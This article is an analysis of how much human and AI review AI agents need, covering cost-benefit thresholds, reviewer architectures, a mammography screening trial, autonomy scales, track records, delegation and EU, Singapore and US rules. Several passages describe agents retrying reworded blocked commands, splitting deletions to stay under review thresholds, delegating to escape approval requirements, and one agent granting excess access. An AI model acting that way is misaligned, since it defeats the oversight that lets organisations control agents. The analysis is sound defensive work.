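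Even a poor reviewer can be worth using to check whether finished work is correct, because errors are much more common than unauthorised actions. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, 8.6% of submissions were wrong, and the best AI reviewer caught only 23% of wrong implementations and rejected 8% of correct ones. If an unnoticed error costs $100, a wrong rejection $5 and a review $1, each review prevents an expected loss of $1.98 and costs $1.37 on average, including wrong rejections.

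The rule assumes that a stopped action stays stopped, but an agent may reword the command and try again. If the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, 43% of harmful actions would get through within three tries. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that recognises a danger once will usually recognise it again, but the risk is still a good reason to limit retries.

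### When is it worth adding a person?

The AI reviewer in the example lets through 17% of harmful actions. A careful person who checks everything it approves, and catches 95% of what it missed, prevents

0.001 × 0.17 × 0.95 × $5,000 = $0.81

per action. If careful reading takes five minutes and costs $5, this isn't worth it. If the action could cause a loss of $500,000, the person prevents about $81 and is clearly worth the money. The calculation assumes that the person's misses are unrelated to the AI's, and the benefit is smaller if they overlook the same things.

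| Chance that the action is harmful | AI review pays if the loss exceeds | Adding a careful person pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2 | $3,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $22 | $31,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $220 | $310,000 |

Between the two thresholds, AI review alone is the better choice. The thresholds are far apart because human review costs almost 300 times as much as AI review and can prevent only the harm that the AI reviewer missed.

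A person can also review many actions at once by reading the agent's plan. Suppose a plan covers 50 actions and costs $5 to read, and the person spots only half of the harmful actions that the AI reviewer would have let through. Reading the plan would still prevent about $21 of expected loss, while paying $5 to approve each action would lose money.

Asking for approval too often may also make people less careful. Anthropic's testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands that came late in a session, possibly because they were tired. If so, each trivial request makes the person less likely to catch a later dangerous command. Applying the rule to each action separately ignores this effect.

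The chance of harm depends on the user's request as well as on the command. If the user says "clean up old branches", perhaps 1 in 20 deletions on the shared server is unwanted. Suppose the AI reviewer catches only 30% of these, the rate Ji and colleagues found for vague requests. Even if a wrong deletion costs only $500, asking the user prevents about $17 per deletion in expected losses that the reviewer would miss. The user can also answer in a few seconds.

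### Reversibility, reach and delay

The size of L depends largely on whether someone can undo the damage, how far it spreads and how long it takes anyone to notice.

Deleting the wrong local branch might cost $10, because the user can restore it in a few minutes. If 1 branch deletion in 1,000 is harmful, AI review costs about 2 cents per deletion and prevents less than a cent of expected loss. On the shared server, the same mistake might cost $500 if a colleague spends a morning looking for her work, or $10,000 if the server has already purged the data and she has to redo two weeks of work. AI review then prevents an expected loss of 42 cents per deletion in the first case and $8.30 in the second.

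Making an action reversible can be better than reviewing it. If a backup costs a few cents and reduces the loss from $5,000 to $50, it prevents $4.95 of expected loss per action, compared with $4.15 for the AI reviewer. The backup prevents more because it also helps when nobody notices the danger beforehand. In one of Wu, Chen and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a database migration (a change to the database's structure), but the command would also have deleted three tables. After Caper blocked it, the agent copied the database and then ran only the migration script.

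Undoing an agent's changes cannot recall a secret, such as a password, that the agent has already sent, as Wu, Chen and colleagues note. In the SABER test, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, which lets the agent act and then undo its changes, compared with 19.7% with no approval, though that difference could be due to chance. For actions that reach outside the sandbox, the researchers suggest routing the agent's traffic through a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. The reviewer can then see what the agent tried to send before anything leaves the machine.

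An action's reach matters because actions beyond the user's own files affect people who never agreed to the risk and may have no backup. A faulty script that would affect one person on a single laptop affects thousands when it is part of a package they install. Their losses belong in L even though the user doesn't bear them, and a company that leaves them out will review too little.

An agent's script that corrupts $50 worth of records every night causes a $50 loss if somebody notices the next morning and a $5,000 loss if nobody notices for 100 days. By then, the backups may contain the corrupted records too. Delayed damage is also harder to recognise in advance, so Caper instructs the reviewer to look for changes that take effect only at a later installation, build or restart. Monitoring that finds problems sooner lowers L and reduces the need for review before the agent acts.

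### Why is it hard to estimate rare disasters?

An agent's record can give a fair estimate of how often it makes ordinary mistakes. If a disaster has never happened, the record shows only that it is not common, and a small error in its estimated probability, p, matters a great deal when the loss, L, is in the millions.

L is just as easy to misjudge. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 harmful actions cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $5 million. The average loss is about $5,100, nearly all of it from the $5 million action. But a company that has recorded 100 harmful actions has a 90% chance of having seen only $100 losses, in which case it would estimate L at $100, about a fiftieth of the true average.

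The catch rate can mislead in the same way. If a reviewer stops 83% of the $100 mistakes but only half of the disasters, it prevents about half of the expected loss. A test made up of ordinary cases would score that reviewer at 83%. It therefore makes sense to test reviewers separately on the most damaging actions, even if someone has to invent the examples.

The rule also treats each action as a separate risk, but many agents may do harm together, as in the attack on Hugging Face. And a loss that would bankrupt a company is worse than its expected value suggests, because the company wouldn't survive to offset it with later savings.

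For these reasons, an organisation shouldn't rely on an estimate of p to allow an action that could ruin it. It can instead limit the loss directly. If an agent's account holds only $1,000, the agent can't spend more than that, however wrong the estimate of p is.

### Should both reviewers have to approve?

An organisation with two reviewers has to decide what happens when they disagree. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* for organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. A project needs both approvals in a hierarchy, but only one in what they call a polyarchy.

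Suppose each screener passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two may approve | 99% | 36% |
| At least two of three must approve | 97% | 10% |

If both screeners must approve a proposal, 81% of good proposals (0.9²) and 4% of bad ones (0.2²) pass. If one approval is enough, 99% of good proposals and 36% of bad ones pass, because a proposal fails only when both screeners reject it. If the screeners tend to make the same mistakes, these figures move towards those for one screener, 90% and 20%.

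The better rule depends on what the mistakes cost. Requiring both screeners to approve rejects 18 more of every 100 good proposals than requiring only one approval, and stops 32 more of every 100 bad ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and a wrong stop costs $2, requiring both is better once a harmful action costs more than about $1,100. This leaves out the cost of the second review, which is higher when both must approve because the second screener has to check everything the first one passed, and for an agent that is nearly everything it does.

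Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) takes the cost of evaluation into account to work out the best committee size and how many members should have to agree. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, argues that both extreme rules are usually inefficient. The two-of-three rule in the table, for example, passes more good proposals than a single screener does, and half as many bad ones.

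Auto mode works like a polyarchy, since an action runs if either the fast filter or the slower review allows it. As the model predicts, adding the slower review cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With the illustrative costs, the slower review saves 16 cents per action by avoiding wrong stops but adds 52 cents of expected loss from missed harmful actions. It would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 3,200 actions were harmful or a wrong stop cost more than $6.40. Either condition could well hold in ordinary coding, where most actions are harmless and constant interruptions lead people to switch the check off.

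Letting a person overrule the AI reviewer also means that an action needs approval from only one of them. In the example, about 17% of the actions the AI blocks are harmful. A careful person who wrongly overrules 5% of those correct blocks adds about $43 of expected loss per block, while removing a false alarm saves only $2. Having the agent look for another way is usually cheaper than asking a person to reconsider every block.

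### One reader or two for a mammogram

Some of the best evidence on matching the amount of review to the risk comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI to decide which scans needed two radiologists.

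Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10 (7.2% of the total). Scans that the software failed to score got the standard double reading. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the scan themselves.

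The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-supported screening | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
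| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its screening found more of the cancers. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial met its goal of showing that the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI.

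The higher catch rate may overstate the benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers could perhaps have been found safely at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. However, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment.

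The trial also can't separate the effects of the risk score and the marks on the scans. The radiologists knew each scan's score, which may have made them more alert to high-risk scans. But they still used their own judgement. Their instructions were to recall women whose scans scored in about the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit this judgement with keeping false alarms low.

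A risk score can also send the second reader to the wrong scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists detected at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but barely changed the second. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader. A harmful command that looks harmless could likewise get a low risk score and miss a second review.

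False alarms matter a lot when nearly every case is harmless. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Wang, 2026) modelled 10,000 women and found that the false alarm rate influenced the results more than any other factor. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI saved about $316,000 and slightly improved health. Using AI alone improved health more, but it cost about $1.35 million more than using two radiologists and produced more false alarms.

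### A different test for the risky cases

A second reading is of limited use if the tumour doesn't show up on the mammogram. Another Swedish trial used AI to choose women for an MRI scan. According to Infobae's *Cáncer de mama* (2026), researchers at the Karolinska Institute had AI examine the negative mammograms of 59,810 women, and it classified 7.6% of the women as being at high risk of a missed cancer. Of these, 1,315 were randomly assigned either to be offered an MRI or to continue with ordinary screening.

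Offering women an MRI reduced late detection over 27 months from 26 to 5 per 1,000, so about 48 women were offered a scan for each late detection avoided. Late detection meant an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. UA.News' *Sweden* reports that the rate in the low-risk group was just under 3 per 1,000 without any MRI, so avoiding one late detection there would have meant offering even a perfect test to more than 330 women. It is too early to tell whether the scans save lives or are worth their cost, and regulators have not approved the AI model for clinical use.

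For its riskiest actions, an agent can gather better evidence, for example by first trying a command on a copy of the data. If the command looks harmless, a second reviewer who only reads it may well miss the same problem the first one did.

### How far does the comparison hold?

MASAI is good evidence that an organisation can concentrate second reviews on a small, high-risk group without missing more cases. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't support dropping the first review. The AI-only option in Wang's study is closer to what many agents do now, but it was modelled rather than tested in a trial.

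Cancer screening can sort cases mainly by the probability of a problem (p), because a missed cancer is serious for any patient. The loss from an agent's mistake (L) can range from a few cents to millions of dollars, so reviewers who relied on a score that measures only how suspicious an action looks would check the wrong actions. A routine-looking payment of $500,000 deserves more attention than a very odd edit to a scratch file.

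An agent can also change its behaviour in response to the review rules, which a tumour can't do in cancer screening. If deletions of fewer than ten files get no review, an agent trying to finish its task may delete nine at a time, and an attacker certainly could. An organisation therefore has to add up related actions before it assigns them to a review tier, just as it would add up related purchases when applying a spending limit.

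The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that each method missed because a regional registry recorded later diagnoses. Few organisations have a similar record for agents. They could review a random sample of the actions that normally go unchecked, but if 1 in 1,000 of those actions were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about one harmful action. They would probably learn more by recording incidents and tracing each one back to the action that caused it and the level of review that action received.

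## How much authority should one agent have, and when should it change?

A cost-benefit rule can show whether one action is worth reviewing, but before an agent starts work, an organisation also has to decide what the agent may do, and later whether it has earned more freedom. Many organisations begin with a published scale of autonomy, which covers only part of what they have to decide.

### Levels of autonomy

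Engineers ranked automation by level long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, which are based on the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
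| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises pages while the user plans and does the research |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares a plan and the work with the user, who can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, but asks which topics to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | Stops only for things like a login or to confirm the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report, while the user can only read the log or switch the agent off |

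*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this scale to describe 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, because they wait for the user's next message after each set of actions. Browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5, and two of the five gave users no easy way to steer a task once it had started. Agents built on business platforms often changed level. HubSpot's agents were at levels 1 to 3 while an employee designed them, but at level 5 once a change in the company's data could trigger them automatically.

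Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none documented, although they acted on their own. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents, so some undocumented controls may exist.

Other scales can put the same agent at a very different level. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of the program the model controls, and its top level is a model that writes and runs new code. A coding agent that asks for permission before every command could be near the top of that scale but near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale. On one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), full autonomy means performing every task without oversight or control, and the paper reports that no such agent is in operation yet. A company that writes "level 3" into a policy therefore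 needs to say which scale it means.

### What a level leaves out

Each level on Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role, but not what the agent can access, how much damage it could do or how long it runs.

Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Requests to move metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the calls may have been simulations, but the results illustrate why an organisation can't infer risk from an agent's level of autonomy.

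Two runs at level 4 can carry different risks if one is longer, because small risks add up. If an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 actions, a run of 10 actions has a 1% chance of including at least one harmful action, and a run of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

Neighbouring levels of autonomy can also be closer in risk than they look. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money on its own with one that first needs the user to click once to approve. If the user clicks without checking, the two are about equally risky.

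*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent for both impact and oversight, which covers some of what an autonomy level leaves out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* keeps an agent's level separate from its permissions. For example, an agent at level A1 can only propose actions, but the value of the actions it proposes may still be limited.

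A useful grant of authority therefore has to specify more than a level. For the branch clean-up, the grant might allow the agent to delete up to 50 local branches in one project before 6 p.m. and require it to ask before changing anything on the server.

### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They collected claims about agents from products, research and news reports, and sorted them by the values at stake, such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. For each value, they considered how the benefits and risks change as the user gives up control.

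Mitchell and colleagues argue that a model's mistake can lead it to choose the wrong tool, and that in an agent that takes many steps, the mistake also carries over into later steps. If the agent can run any code it writes, nothing limits how far the result departs from what people wanted. Mitchell and colleagues accept that some benefits also grow with autonomy, but they think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance.

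They did not measure how quickly risk rises from one level to the next. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face itself is close to what they feared. But their conclusion is about agents that can exceed their limits, so it applies less strongly to an agent that can't leave a well-built sandbox, even if it never asks for approval. Feng and colleagues think even a level 5 agent may be justifiable in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's intervention would introduce errors.

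Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI want to move towards giving agents more autonomy. They write that the company should aim for agents that people can trust with "the same level of permissions as employees", but "We do not live in that future today". In a footnote, they suggest that it could arrive as soon as late 2026. One reason they give for more autonomy is that tight restrictions also create risks, because frustrated users turn the safeguards off.

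Anthropic's claim that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them also rests on its own staff's experience. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released better models in that period, so the fall in interventions may have resulted from the improvement rather than caused it. Both companies also profit when people hand more work to agents.

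"The same permissions as employees" is an imprecise standard, since a company doesn't give every employee access to the payroll. A person also uses a permission at human speed and in one place at a time, while thousands of copies of a model can use it at once and may all make the same mistake. So even an agent as trustworthy as a good employee would probably need a tighter limit on the total damage its copies could do.

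### How much can a clean record prove?

Employees often get more authority after a period of good work, and an organisation can treat an agent the same way. But it takes a very long clean record to show that failures are rare.

Suppose an agent's actions fail independently, each with the same unknown probability p. The chance of n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.3%, the agent would complete 1,000 actions without a failure only about 5% of the time. Such a record therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit on p after n actions without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

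| Clean actions | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected loss per action at that rate, if a failure costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $150 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | $1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | $0.15 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, but the record alone can't show that. To establish that the expected loss is below $1 per action, an organisation would need 15,000 actions without a failure if a failure costs $5,000, and 1.5 million if it costs $500,000. A record can justify more authority fairly soon over actions whose failures cause small losses. Most organisations will never have enough evidence to justify it for the most damaging actions, and they would do better to cap the loss.

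The evidence is usually weaker than you would expect from the number of actions. If people notice only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. A thousand deletions by one script may count as only one decision, because a script that is right once will probably be right every time.

An organisation that wants to remove the reviewer also has to count the actions the reviewer correctly stopped as failures, because the record should reflect how the agent would perform alone. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the reviewer correctly stops five of them. The agent and reviewer together have no failures, which puts the upper limit on their failure rate at about 0.3%. Without the reviewer there would have been five failures, which puts the upper limit for the agent alone at about 1%.

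### When the agent changes

An agent's track record applies to a particular model with particular instructions and tools, doing a particular kind of work. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that take this into account. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would become invalid if the developer gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database, or moved it to a new environment. Renewal could be quicker after a minor update.

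One proposed way to find an agent's level is to run it first with no help. If it falls short of a set pass rate, a user helps a little more in each round until it reaches that rate, and the least help it needs determines its level. This would show how much help the agent needs to finish its tasks, but an organisation would have to test separately whether it stays within its authority.

A new model version may fail less often overall and still fail in places where the old one didn't. Ignoring the old model's record would be wasteful, but carrying it over in full would be risky. One compromise is to count each old action as a fraction of a new one. If 10,000 clean actions by the old model count for a tenth each, and the new model has 500 of its own, the total is 1,500 and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.2%. The fraction is a judgement, and it should be close to 1 only when very little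 has changed.

An agent's past record may count for almost nothing when it starts a new kind of task. A thousand clean edits to documentation, for example, are hardly any evidence that it will handle payments correctly. A new tool can also increase the possible loss from a failure, and then the same failure rate would no longer justify the same authority. After changing an agent, an organisation can quickly rebuild part of the agent's record by having it repeat old tasks on copies of the data.

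### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Dixon's method blends an AI's recommendation with one from a validated process, and it can change the weight given to the AI's recommendation at every decision. Suppose a fund has to decide how much of an asset to hold. The market is either calm or stressed, but nobody can directly observe which. The numbers here are invented, but the steps follow Dixon's equations.

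Yesterday, the fund thought there was a 20% chance that the market was stressed. It knows from experience that a calm market becomes stressed the next day 10% of the time, and a stressed one stays stressed 80% of the time. Before any new evidence, today's chance of stress is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 24%

The AI then reads the news and puts the chance of stress at 70%. Bayes' rule combines the two figures:

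(0.7 × 0.24) / (0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.76) = 42%

The next step is to calculate a measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how uncertain the belief is, from 0 (certain) to 1 (an even split). D measures how far the belief has moved since the previous day, and C is the expected loss. If the loss is 10 in a stressed market and 1 in a calm one, then H is 0.983, D is 0.130 and C is 4.82, so Belief-at-Risk is about 5.4. Yesterday it was about 2.0, assuming the belief hadn't changed from the day before.

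Finally, the fund chooses the AI's weight, α. In a simplified version, it picks the weight with the highest score on

4α − 0.5 × Belief-at-Risk × α − 2.5α²

The first term is the expected gain from the AI's advice, the second penalizes relying on the AI when Belief-at-Risk is high, and the third penalizes departing from the validated process. Dixon's full version also counts other risks, the cost of intervening, and the effect on later decisions. Suppose the fund can choose a weight of 0, 0.3, 0.6, or 0.9, and that the AI recommends holding 20% while the validated process recommends 10%.

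| | Yesterday | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a stressed market | 20% | 42% |
| Belief-at-Risk | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Best weight for the AI | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share of the fund in the asset | 16% | 13% |

The AI loses half its weight in a day, although it has made no known mistake, because the situation has become more uncertain and misjudging it would do more harm.

In Dixon's simulations of an AI that became unreliable, the largest fall in the portfolio's value averaged 12.5% with the method and 34.8% when the AI decided alone. When the AI was excellent, the portfolio grew more slowly with the method, by 6.1% a year instead of 8.9%.

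One weakness is that the AI supplies some of the evidence that sets its own weight. If it had put the chance of stress at 1% instead of 70%, the fund's belief would have dropped to 0.3% and the best weight would have risen to 0.9, whether or not the AI was right. Dixon shows that an AI can't gain weight merely by reporting more confidence, but that result applies to a separate confidence score, not to the probabilities. The full method also tracks the AI's past reliability, which should offer some protection. Because an agent can influence its own weight through what it reports, an organisation shouldn't widen an agent's authority based on the agent's own reports of success.

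### How users extend autonomy in practice

Individual users seem to give agents more autonomy gradually. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

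Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

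People were also less involved in more complex work. Among calls from agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Claude classified the calls and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. Each user message led to about 10 actions. The figure was 5 for users who seemed to be novices at the task and 12 for experts. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work and the people. After adjusting for these, each of the four steps up in expertise came with about 9% more actions per message.

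A user's greater expertise may be a good reason to give an agent more authority, because an expert can define the task more precisely and is more likely to notice when something goes wrong. Anthropic also found verifiable evidence of success, such as passing tests, about twice as often in sessions with apparent experts as in sessions with novices.

Long experience with an agent provides some evidence too. At about four turns a session and 10 actions a turn, 750 sessions come to 30,000 actions. If none of them did serious harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at 0.01% per action. But the user has probably changed models several times in that time, and many of those actions only read files. The record may support letting the agent edit and test code without asking, but it is weak evidence of how safely the agent will act the first time it touches a live database.

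Anthropic advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, because it says this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, but step-by-step approval did poorly in its later experiment, which gives the advice some support.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also try to train models to respect limits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Anthropic also gives Claude narrower guidelines on matters such as cybersecurity requests and connections to tools, which Claude should put ahead of general helpfulness. These guidelines should never conflict with the constitution, which takes precedence over the company's other guidance.

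Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. In Claude Code, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. OpenAI trains its model to obey company policy even when the user has removed the sandbox, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

Such training probably makes an agent less likely to exceed its authority, but doesn't rule this out. In the billing-data incident at Anthropic, for example, a separate reviewer had to stop Claude from granting far more access than the employee had asked for. In the cost-benefit rule, training lowers the chance of harm, p, while a permission system can limit the loss, L. An organisation needs the permission system most where a single failure would cause a very large loss.

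### Passing authority on

An agent that can start other agents must also be unable to give them more authority than it has, so that authority never grows as it passes down a chain. For example, an orchestrator that may delete only local branches can't let a sub-agent delete branches on the server. Amazon's L3M enforces this limit in software.

Permission to delegate can be separate from permission to act alone. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, agents at level A3 can act alone within their limits, but only agents at level A4 can also give part of their authority to others.

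Requirements to ask for approval must also pass from an agent to its sub-agents. Feng and colleagues count another AI as a user if it issued the request, so a sub-agent at level 4 might get all its approvals from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator needs a person's permission to access the server, the sub-agent must need a person's permission too. Otherwise the orchestrator could avoid the requirement by delegating the job.

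Limiting the authority an agent can delegate is not enough when the other agent already has powers the first one lacks. Suppose a maintenance agent can delete branches on the server as part of its regular duties. An orchestrator without that permission could ask it to delete them. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with less authority gets a program with more to act for them. To prevent it, the software must allow an action only if every agent in the chain has permission to take it.

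*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an agent's authority as a mandate that its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) can revoke. The paper is theoretical, but it usefully distinguishes the principal at the top of the chain from the party that assigns a subtask, which may be another agent. It also separates revoking a mandate from shutting an agent down. A customer may be able to revoke the mandate while the software vendor controls the shutdown, so an agent can lose its authority and keep running.

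When the user withdraws permission from the orchestrator, every sub-agent should lose its share of that permission. This is hard to guarantee if some sub-agents run on other companies' machines. A simple safeguard is to have permissions expire automatically, for example after an hour, so that a sub-agent that misses the withdrawal can't continue indefinitely.

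## When must the reviewer be a person?

Software can enforce most limits on an agent's authority, and another AI can review many of the actions that remain. An organisation might still need a person because the law requires one, because someone has to answer for the decision, or because an AI reviewer may share the fault that caused the agent's mistake. However, someone who answers for an agent doesn't have to approve each of its actions, and a test or a fixed rule can sometimes guard against a shared fault as well as a person can.

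### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee them effectively. High-risk is a legal category that includes systems for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires that the overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

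These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys.

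Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't rule out an AI reviewer. A company could probably have an AI check each step of a hiring agent's work while a recruiter monitors the results and can overrule them, but it couldn't make the AI the only overseer. An agent that tidies up Git branches normally isn't a high-risk system, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it.

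Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station's camera footage against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. An AI can't replace either person. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are probably among the main users of such systems.

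The two people don't have to come from different organisations. Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, allows one of them to be the person operating the system (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text on its website). They must still verify the match separately, and the Sydney nurses hardly ever did their checks that way. Software could help by hiding the first person's verdict until the second has entered theirs.

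### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, for example where a contract makes the automated decision necessary or the person has explicitly consented. In both of these cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

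Article 22 still applies to a decision if a company adds an AI reviewer, because a decision that two AI systems make is solely automated. Where an exception applies, a company can use an AI reviewer to make its decisions more accurate, but people who contest a decision must be able to reach a human.

A token human step may not be enough either. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

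In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 that would make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a later draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appears to have dropped those changes. The existing article stays in force unless the Council and the European Parliament agree to change it.

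### Guidance in Singapore and for US banks

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users could add their own limits, for example on the size of a purchase. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

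IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do. It says that automated measures, including agents that monitor other agents, should complement human oversight. An organisation that follows this advice can therefore use AI reviewers widely, but not in place of a person at the most important checkpoints.

US bank regulators have long had guidance on who should check the statistical models that banks use, for example to estimate risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, replaced the version from 2011. It describes "effective challenge", a critical analysis by experts who know enough to find a model's problems, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the problems fixed. The guidance calls these experts "individuals", so it evidently means people,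 though it doesn't prevent them from using AI tools.

However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so it neither permits nor forbids a bank to have an AI review an agent. Its principles are also not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from one of the other two regulators, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use such AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from a consultancy, still described that request as planned.

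| Rule | Status | Can an AI do the reviewing? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | It can help, but people must be able to oversee the system |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Binding from December 2027 | No, two people must verify each match, with exceptions |
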